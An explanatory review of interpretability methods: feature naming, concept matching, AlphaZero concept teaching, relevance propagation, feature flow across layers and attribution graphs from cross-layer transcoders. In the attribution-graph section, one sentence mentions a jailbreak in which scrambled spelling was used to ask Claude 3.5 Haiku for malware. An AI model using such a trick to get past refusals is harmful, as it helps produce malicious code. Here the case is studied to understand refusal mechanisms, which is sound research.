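Stronger models produce much better names than the default, but fewer than half of the texts written from their names activate the feature. They also improve the output score by only about three percentage points. This small gain makes sense if the models choose names from the texts that activate a feature, because those texts show only indirectly what the feature does to the output.

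A name can be true but too broad. Neuronpedia described a feature in Gemma-2-9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about a button in a web page fitted this description but didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer's name mentioned the programming language Dart, and a text based on that name produced an activation of 135.5. The highest activation previously recorded was 80.6, so even the top examples understated how strongly the feature could respond.

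The trained explainer did better on the first test partly because its training rewarded names that led to texts with high activations, which is nearly what the test measures. Its higher output score is more convincing, because the training did not reward that score directly. But in the second layer of Gemma-2-27B, its output score was 38.3%, slightly below GPT-5's 40.0%.

### Whether whole systems of concepts match

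Even if many features have good names, the network may use different categories from people. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,628 human concepts and 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Most of the concepts were about a token's spelling, such as "starts with *s*" or "starts with *st*", but some were word lists, such as weekdays and countries.

They matched each human concept to the feature that was active on the fewest tokens overall, among features active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They then matched that feature to the smallest human concept that contained at least 70% of the tokens that activated it. If human concepts and features corresponded closely, most concepts would lead back to themselves. Only 0.3% did, although the figure was 6% for single letters. More than a third led back to a broader concept. For example, the features for letters tended to mean "this letter near the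 start", so the one for *b* also responded to "getBean" and "listBox".

The features also mostly failed to reflect relations between concepts. If features matched concepts, the feature for "starts with *s* and has a space before it" would be active exactly where the features for "starts with *s*" and "has a space before it" were both active. This was true of such combinations in 0 to 4% of cases. Every word that starts with *tw* also starts with *t*, so the feature for *tw* should be active only where the feature for *t* is. This held in only 0.8% of pairs of narrower and broader concepts. In one SAE, the best match for *tw* was the feature for *w*. Outside spelling, the features for weekdays and months were often active where the feature for time words in general was not.

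The figure of 0.3% probably overstates the mismatch. About two-thirds of the human concepts were three-letter beginnings such as *str*, and there is no obvious reason for an SAE to have a separate feature for each of them. The method also allowed only one feature per concept. Starting from the SAE gave better results. When a language model described a feature, the description led back to the same feature 46% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that this direction is easier because a language model can describe almost any set of words, while an SAE has a fixed set of features.

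In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) allowed several features per concept. They compared the features of three language models, which they call atoms, with HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings using basic units called sememes. For each sememe, they looked for the single atom, and then the combination of atoms from different layers, that best picked out the words with that sememe. A single atom was enough for only about 1% of sememes, and most needed more than six.

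Combinations of atoms matched the sememes much better than single atoms did. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer pieces of meaning from which the network builds human concepts. This is plausible, but the best combination will always match at least as well as the best single atom, and a search over many atoms can also fit chance patterns in the data. They showed that combinations spread over more layers did not match better, which doesn't rule out an advantage from using more atoms. A stronger test would choose the atoms using some of the words and measure the match on others.

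### Teaching a concept that has no name

If some features match no human concept, a network might use distinctions that people can't express. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers could locate such a representation, measure when it is active and change it without being able to say what it means. Their argument is partly mathematical. An idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some of them can't be described. This does not show that trained networks use any of those properties, and they treat that as an open empirical question.

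Researchers can use the chess program AlphaZero to study a milder case, in which a concept lacks a name but people may still be able to learn it. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players did not already have.

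They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse sequences that it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a vector *v* with few non-zero entries such that

*v*·*h*(chosen) ≥ *v*·*h*(rejected)

at every step, where *h* is the activation for the position at that step. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. No human labels were involved, so the result was a direction without a name.

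Most of these vectors were not useful, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the earlier version learned more from these positions than from random ones, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each vector better than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of those left.

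Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
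| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47% correct, where "correct" means choosing AlphaZero's move. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of this weakness, White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this and a second puzzle as using tactical threats for long-term goals, but they say their description may be incomplete and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

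The study suggests that examples can sometimes teach a concept that nobody has managed to name. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proof of concept, with four players and about 50 puzzles in each round. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have just learned to look for surprising moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions to control for general learning, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison.

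## Following concepts from layer to layer

One unit may respond to feathers and a unit in a later layer to birds, but this doesn't show that the network uses feathers to recognise birds. To build a semantic pathway, researchers have to link concepts that they found separately in each layer. Some link two units because their vectors are similar, others because the units tend to be active on the same inputs. Neither shows that one unit affects the other, as it must if the link is a step in the network's computation. Other methods estimate how much one unit affects another, but usually without changing anything in the network.

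### Passing relevance backwards

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from an image network's output and works back towards the input. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, based it on an older method that divides a class's score among the units that contributed to it. Suppose unit *i* adds *z*ᵢⱼ (its activation times the connection weight) to the input of unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of everything that *j* receives. If *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, the share that goes back to *i* is

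*R*(*i*←*j*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all later units, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

CRP lets the user pass relevance through chosen units only. These are usually filters, the neurons that an image network applies at every position. If the user starts from "dog" and keeps only the filter for fur, the result is a map of where fur counted towards "dog". The total relevance that flows from one filter to an earlier one measures the strength of the link between them.

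In one example, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. A late filter that Achtibat and colleagues had named "animal on branch" drew its relevance from earlier filters for horizontal wood, knobbly brown textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. The graph applies to this photograph, and other inputs may activate the same filter through different earlier filters.

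These links describe influence, but a concept's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose the filter receives 3 from "feathers" and −1 from "sky", so its output and relevance are both 2. The formula assigns a relevance of 3 to feathers and −1 to sky. Removing feathers would leave −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output would fall by 2 instead of 3.

Achtibat and colleagues tested some filters by intervention. Some photographs of safes in ImageNet have a watermark, and several filters in a version of VGG-16 respond to its white strokes. For one such photograph, they set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another. They concluded that the filters helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. The experiment tested how the filters affect the network's answer, but it did not test the links between filters in different layers.

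They also found that filters with similar activations can play opposite roles. Four filters in one layer all responded to buttons or keys, often in the same parts of an image. The two for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did the reverse. The fourth hardly mattered for either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four because they respond alike would have hidden these differences in how the network uses them.

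### Links between discovered concepts

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis take images of one class, divide them into regions with similar activations, and cluster these regions separately at each layer. The centre *q* of each cluster represents a concept, so a concept doesn't need its own filter.

To link an earlier concept to a later one, they train a CAV *v* that separates the earlier concept's regions from random images. Then they take each region *x* of the later concept and calculate whether a small step along *v* would bring its later activation closer to *q*:

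*S*(*x*) = −∇‖*f*(*h*) − *q*‖ · *v*

Here *h* is the activation of *x* at the earlier layer, *f* is the part of the network between the two layers, and the minus sign makes *S*(*x*) positive when the distance shrinks. The weight of the link is the share of regions with a positive *S*(*x*). This weight is a TCAV score with a later concept in place of a class, so it has the same weaknesses as TCAV.

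In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", concepts for wheels and asphalt led to "wheel on the road" in the next layer. In the three networks that Kowal and colleagues analysed at every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through. The number then fell to about two in the final layer, typically the object and its background.

The graphs can also suggest where an error began. A ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, a passenger vehicle that often has a folding hood. The wheels and handlebars were closest to concepts from the tricycle graph, but from the second analysed layer onward the hood and background were closer to rickshaw concepts. Kowal and colleagues say this may have caused the mistake. They could have tested this by replacing the hood's activations with those of a typical tricycle.

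They did intervene on the concepts themselves, subtracting a randomly chosen concept from the activations at each of four layers for 50 classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, but that is an easy comparison because activations may hardly vary along random directions. To check the links, the researchers averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class. This average correlated with the class's logit when the input contained only regions showing that concept. The weights therefore seem to be a rough guide to which concepts favour a class, but an average over many paths can be right even if individual links are wrong.

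### From strokes to the digit 7

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) link concepts that tend to occur together. They trained a three-layer network to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and gave it 21 concepts on three levels: strokes, shapes made of strokes, and the digits themselves. For each filter, they generated a picture of the pattern it had learned, laid this over an input image and ran the result through the network. An attention component at the end assigned a weight to each concept.

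To link concept *i* at one filter to concept *j* at a filter in the next layer, they rank the images by each concept's weight and calculate Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an image's two ranks and *n* is the number of images. Suppose "cornered shape" ranks five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and "digit 7" ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

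The concept transition matrix contains the absolute values of these correlations, with each row divided by its sum. If "cornered shape" has correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with three later concepts, its row is 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Mu and colleagues call these entries transition probabilities, but correlations of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 would give the same row. Correlations of −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would too, even though the first concept would then tend to get less weight when "cornered shape" gets more. However, Mu and colleagues apply a separate threshold to the original correlations before they count a link as part of a pathway.

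In Mu and colleagues' main example, "vertical stroke" and "curve" lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7". They compare this to how people build a digit from simple shapes, though most people would probably describe a 7 as a horizontal stroke and a slanted one. The matrix compares concepts in pairs, so it can't show that the stroke and the curve *jointly* produce the corner. Strong correlations between successive concepts also don't guarantee a strong correlation between the first and the last. If "vertical stroke" and "cornered shape" have a correlation of 0.7, and so do "cornered shape" and "digit 7", the correlation between "vertical stroke" and "digit 7" can still be zero.

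A more basic problem is that the link between the two filters' concept weights doesn't measure what the first filter passes to the second, because both weights come from complete runs through the network. If corners are prominent in the same pictures as the digit 7, the two weights will rise and fall together whether or not the network uses corners to recognise a 7.

The same problem affects a second network, which Mu and colleagues trained to distinguish carnivores from herbivores using 49 concepts. For seals, "black" and "furry" led to body parts such as "tail" and "claw", then to traits such as "fast", and finally to "is seal". "Quadrupedal" also appeared, although seals don't walk on four legs. The researchers suggest this is because seals have four limbs and often adopt postures similar to those of four-legged animals. They may be right, but "quadrupedal" could also appear because its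 weight varies with that of "furry" or "tail".

Mu and colleagues tested the pathways by cutting the connections between linked filters, starting with the strongest correlations. In the digit network, the first cuts barely affected accuracy, which they attribute to redundant pathways. Cutting about 30% of these connections lowered accuracy from 99.6% to around 50%, the same as guessing. When they instead cut nearly 95% of the connections outside the pathways, accuracy was still about 60%. The selected connections therefore matter more as a group. But each cut removes everything that one filter passes to another, so the test provides little evidence about whether "cornered shape" is the right name for what passed between them.

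In the animal network, cutting the pathways reduced accuracy to as little as 40%, which is worse than guessing. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that the cuts disrupted essential semantic structure. However, the two classes were split 60 to 40, so a broken network that assigns every image to the same class would score 60% or 40%. The other kinds of cuts reduced accuracy to about 60%, so the difference between the cuts may only reflect which class the broken network picks.

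### Each input as a sequence of clusters

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) groups the training activations at each of several layers into numbered clusters. It then describes each new input by the nearest cluster at each layer, so 2→5→1 means cluster 2 in the first chosen layer, cluster 5 in the next and cluster 1 in the last. Two clusters are linked because the same inputs fall into both, and the researchers state that these links are statistical, not causal.

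To see whether the paths reveal what a network relies on, they trained one on pictures of cats and dogs in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. These were the main paths:

| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The first path contains 52 cats but only two pictures without a blue patch, so at least 50 cats with blue patches followed the same path as the dogs. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%. This confirms that the network relied on the patches, but they changed only the images, not anything along a path.

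They also measured what they call faithfulness, the share of inputs for which a second model can predict the network's answer from the path alone. For a network that classifies hair colour, faithfulness reached about 90% with 15 clusters in the final layer. With five clusters there, it was 81% for the whole path and 71% for the final layer alone, so the earlier layers add some information, but much of the score comes from the final layer. A path can also predict an answer without describing how the network computed it. In the same network, shifting photographs by up to 5% changed about 19% of the cluster assignments but only about 9% of the answers, so different paths often lead to the same answer.

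The method scales fairly well. With four layers of a vision transformer, 800,000 paths were possible, but ImageNet images followed only 28,712 of them. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. A language model suggested names such as "cool blue hues" by comparing images from paths that differed at a single layer. These names describe what a group of images has in common, which may not be what the network responds to.

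### Matching features in language models

SAEs are usually trained separately for each layer, so feature 500 in one layer's SAE has no special relation to feature 500 in the next layer's. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduces SAE Match, which pairs each feature in one layer with exactly one in another, choosing the pairs that minimize the total difference between their SAE weights. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the method first multiplies each feature's decoder direction by the threshold above which the feature becomes active.

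A language model judged almost none of the feature pairs from Gemma-2-2B's early layers to have the same meaning, but the share rose after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues found that, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, meanings stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. They suspect that the early layers did worse because features there have several meanings, or because the early dictionaries differ in how many features are active at once.

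Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, instead compared when features were active, using 10 million tokens of text and GPT-2-small. They found several patterns:

| Pattern | Example or frequency |
|---|---|
| Persists | A feature for "panic" has a close match in each layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96–0.99 |
| Specialises | A feature for "evidence" in many contexts leads to one for evidence in court |
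| Merges | Two features for current events or states lead to one for the word "currently" |
| Appears or vanishes | More than half of the features at each layer, and about 80% in later layers |

The last row depends on the cut-off, because a feature counts as passed on only if its correlation with a feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. Some features may also lack a match because of how the dictionaries were trained. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs for the *same* layer can differ in many features. Balcells and colleagues checked whether vanished features remained in the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no evidence of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

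They say some merges resemble logic gates. For example, whenever a feature for Estonia was active, two features in the previous layer, one for the Baltic region and one for places such as Estonia, were almost always active too. They compare this to an AND gate, but with a true AND gate, the Estonia feature would also be active whenever both of the others were. The Estonia feature might just copy the feature for places such as Estonia, while the Baltic feature is active because Estonia is a Baltic country.

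Matches between features can also reveal inaccurate labels. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 had the labels "padding or cushioning" and "objects with flat surfaces", but the first actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads".

### Similar directions along a chain

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trace features backwards through Gemma-2-2B by comparing decoder directions. They compare each feature in the residual stream after a layer with the features in the residual stream before that layer and in the outputs of its attention and neuron blocks. If the only close match is in the earlier residual stream, they assume the feature was passed on. If the only close match is in a block's output, the feature may be new. If there are close matches in both, the block probably modified an existing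 feature.

One of the chains found by Laptev and colleagues ends in a feature for particle physics at layer 24. The chain's layer 7 feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a neuron-block feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 with the preceding residual feature, which concerns dark matter. They interpret this as the block adding measurement to an existing physics theme, though the small overlap with dark matter leaves room for other interpretations. A chain can also change subject gradually when its links are stronger, because two links with a similarity of 0.8 each can connect features that are 74 degrees apart, a similarity of only 0.28.

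A chain can still be informative. Earlier researchers had found that strongly steering with a feature for London made Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions. When Laptev and colleagues traced this feature back, they found that the earlier features in its chain were about fashion. This fits the steering result, though they built the chain after they knew what to look for.

Different layers of a transformer are likely to have similar directions, because what an earlier layer writes to the residual stream can remain there. But the same direction may have different effects at different layers. At layer 5, a feature for "panic" could affect the calculations of many later layers, while near the end the same direction might only make the word "panic" more likely. The filters for buttons and keys were an earlier example of units that respond alike but can have opposite effects.

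### Deleting the predecessor

Balagansky and colleagues tested their feature matches by skipping a layer of Gemma. They replaced the features active before that layer with the matching features from the following layer, then let the model continue. From layer 10 onward, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But reusing the SAE's reconstruction of the earlier activation, without matching any features, worked at least as well, so the test mainly shows that neighbouring layers have similar activations.

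Balcells and colleagues deleted one feature at a time and measured how much its partner in the next layer changed. Pairs with higher correlations tended to show larger effects, but the researchers call their measures only weak indicators of causation. A second feature may also have kept some partners active, hiding the deleted feature's influence.

Laptev and colleagues tested links most directly. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they deleted the matched predecessor of an active feature and checked whether the feature switched off. Deleting the most similar predecessor worked much better than deleting one chosen at random from the five most similar, so decoder similarity contains some causal information. When a feature had several active predecessors, they usually had to delete all of them to switch it off, and even then it often stayed active, which suggests that the method had missed other causes.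 The largest group of features in Gemma had no active predecessor among the matches.

They also suppressed scientific topics in Gemma's text by weakening related features in several layers at once, which worked better than weakening only the features they started from. This shows the matches are useful for steering, but not that the features affect one another in the order drawn, since each could influence the text separately.

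To test a path such as "cornered shape" to "digit 7", a researcher would first change "cornered shape" at the earlier layer and check that both "digit 7" at the later layer and the network's answer change. The researcher would then repeat the change while holding "digit 7" at its original value. If the answer still changes, "cornered shape" must also affect it by another route.

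## Attribution graphs: tracing the steps of one answer in a language model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic calculate how much each feature active on a single prompt contributes to later features, instead of inferring links from similar directions or matching activity. They draw the result as an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the prompt through features to the next token. To make the calculation possible, they build a simplified copy of the language model. The graph describes the copy exactly, but it describes the original only to the extent that the two work the same way.

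### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP block. An SAE feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so the feature's effect on a feature beyond the block is hard to calculate. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it avoids this problem by predicting the block's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace connections between features. Transcoders may also recover a network's own features more accurately than SAEs do. In an artificial test with known features, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity to the true output directions of 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for an SAE.

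Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let *x*ₗ be the residual stream at layer *l* and *y*ₗ the output of that layer's MLP block. The feature activations *z*ₗ and the reconstruction *ŷ*ₗ are

*z*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*(1→*l*)*z*₁ + *D*(2→*l*)*z*₂ + … + *D*(*l*→*l*)*z*ₗ

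Here *E*ₗ contains the directions that the features read, and *D*(*k*→*l*) contains the directions that the features of layer *k* write to layer *l*. JumpReLU sets any value below a feature's threshold to zero. Training minimises ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖², summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty for each feature *i*:

λ tanh(*c*‖*d*ᵢ‖*z*ᵢ)

The vector *d*ᵢ joins all the directions that feature *i* writes, end to end, and λ and *c* are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off, the penalty is only slightly larger for a very active feature than for a moderately active one.

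The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token. Each feature can write to several layers, which makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1.

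### From a copy of the model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first ran the 18-layer model with every MLP output replaced by its reconstruction. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The share would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they excluded tokens the original model predicted confidently. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), the replacement for a much smaller open model matched 98.7% of tokens, but on a narrow set of task prompts.

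To study one prompt, they make the copy's output match the original model's exactly. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier tokens, and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps. They hold both fixed in the copy, then add the error *y*ₗ − *ŷ*ₗ back at every layer and token. These steps guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

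With these parts fixed, each feature's value before its threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is the weight of the edge between them:

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *z*ₛ × Σₗ *d*ₛ(*l*)ᵀ*J*ₗ*e*ₜ

In this formula, *d*ₛ(*l*) is the direction that *s* writes to layer *l*, and *e*ₜ is the direction that *t* reads. The matrix *J*ₗ describes how the residual stream and frozen attention carry information from one to the other. The sum runs from the layer of *s* to the last layer before *t*.

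Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) to one layer and (0, 0.5) to the next. A later feature reads the direction (0.6, 0.8), and attention passes on half of the "Digital" feature's output. The edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 1. If other features add 0.4 and an error term subtracts 0.1, the later feature's value is 1.3, which is above its threshold of 1, so it is active. Deleting the "Digital" feature would leave 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the later feature would fall from 1.3 to zero, a larger drop than the edge weight of 1.

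Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge, divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, and multiply these shares along each path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all its paths. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. This removes roughly nine nodes in ten. For one acronym prompt, the graph has 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. Because the calculation ignores signs, a node can rank as influential even when its positive and negative effects cancel out.

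Finally, someone labels the remaining features, mainly by reading the texts that activate them, and combines features with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

### Three paths to "DAG"

The 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the single token "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one group.

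The graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter:

- "Digital" promotes features for an acronym that continues with D, which the researchers label "say D_".
- "Analytics" promotes "say _A", for an A in second place, which in turn promotes "say DA_".
- "Group" promotes features for a G in third place.

The paths meet at a "say DAG" feature, which raises the score of the "DAG" token. Each word group also has a direct edge to the output, because attention can carry some of its information there without passing through another feature. Some other features respond to text inside an acronym, and others respond to an acronym that starts with N. These help explain why the model writes an acronym and doesn't repeat the N.

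"National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the model attends to, and the graph doesn't explain that.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the graph treats attention as fixed, it can show what information moved between tokens but not why. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

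Error terms hide other steps because they feed into features, but nothing in the graph feeds into them. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusing. By default, the graph also shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names switch them off. If Haiku invents a fact about someone, the important event may be that a "can't answer" feature stayed off, which the graph wouldn't show.

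### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph's edges are predictions about the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing features in that model. For the acronym, they reversed the sign of every activation in a group of features. Reversing each word's group weakened the features for its letter, and reversing the group for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph.

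These results are less impressive for direct edges than for longer paths, because the researchers also froze attention during the tests, so the effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the numbers used to calculate the edge. The tests are informative mainly about whether the change continues along the path to "DAG". Reversing "say _A" barely affected the output until the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. They also chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect for each group.

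Addition is a sharper test because even a wrong answer can be informative. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

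In a broader test on 20 prompts, researchers deleted each feature in turn and measured how later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. The researchers also made the same changes in the copy and the original model and compared the effects on the activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter and to nearby links, but long chains of links need separate tests.

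### The right output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can give the right outputs without computing them as the original does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note with preliminary results, demonstrates this with a network that replaces every number in its input with its absolute value. The network handles each number separately:

|*x*ᵢ| = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

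A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then repeated one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that had memorised *p*:

*p* × ReLU(λ*p*·*x* − *b*)

The sparsity penalty encourages this because one feature can replace three. Suppose λ = 1 and *b* = 2. For the input *p*, the dot product *p*·*x* is 3, so the feature correctly outputs 1 × *p*. If the first input rises to 1.1, the original network changes only the first output, giving (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …), but the memorised feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …). An attribution graph for *p* would wrongly show that the second and third inputs help produce the first output.

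As a possible remedy, Olah suggests penalising differences between the transcoder's slopes and those of the original block, since the slopes describe how each output responds to each input. This removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition may blur the slopes.

The training penalty also encourages CLTs to skip steps. If a feature already writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing another of the same length to a second layer increases the length of *d*ᵢ by only 41%, whereas adding a new feature in the second layer would incur a separate penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network of logical operations with a known circuit. The CLT reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced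 a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections. This matters for real graphs such as the Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's shorter graph leaves out this exchange, whether or not it takes place in the original model.

A more general doubt is about the features themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found many features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These features typically account for about half of all feature activity in later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the slopes of the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to those of the MLP block. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together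 reached only about 0.05. The others also varied more between training runs.

This weakens the case for abandoning neurons, at least when they are strongly active. But slopes describe only small changes, and some concepts seem to need a transcoder. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, which was true of almost no neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such concepts. They also found that in two CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, which they consider preliminary evidence against the cross-layer links.

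### Graphs for open models

Other researchers can now make these graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training CLTs, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a library that builds and tests graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a 2025 report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. In most of their comparisons, CLTs captured more of the computation than separate transcoders did, though not dramatically more. In many cases, there were too many error terms for the researchers to trace the important steps.

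An attribution graph has been compared to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Earlier work found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. The graphs instead contain features like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but the table entries don't show that the numbers lie along a helix. The concepts in a graph therefore depend partly on the kind of transcoder used to produce it.

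### Grouping features automatically

Labelling and grouping the features of one graph by hand can take an experienced researcher two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each feature and then group the descriptions. They tried this on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which presumably requires identifying Texas before answering Austin. The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 graphs. Suppressing this group made the correct capital less likely, and amplifying it made the capital more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to describe the known steps.

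Grouping features by their descriptions alone ignores the edges, so it can combine features that do opposite things. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares which input tokens drive two units and which outputs the units promote. The combined score is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the input similarity and *b* is the output similarity, with negative similarities set to zero. Two units with similar inputs but opposite effects therefore score zero. On neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this method almost never grouped units with entirely opposite effects, whereas standard clustering methods did so for 10–23% of pairs.

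Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test each feature on four or five new prompts about the same concepts. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in Gemma-2-2B was most active on "is". On the new prompts, it was active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever came just before "capital", so they labelled it "say capital" rather than treating it as a detector for "is". Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features that share both form a group.

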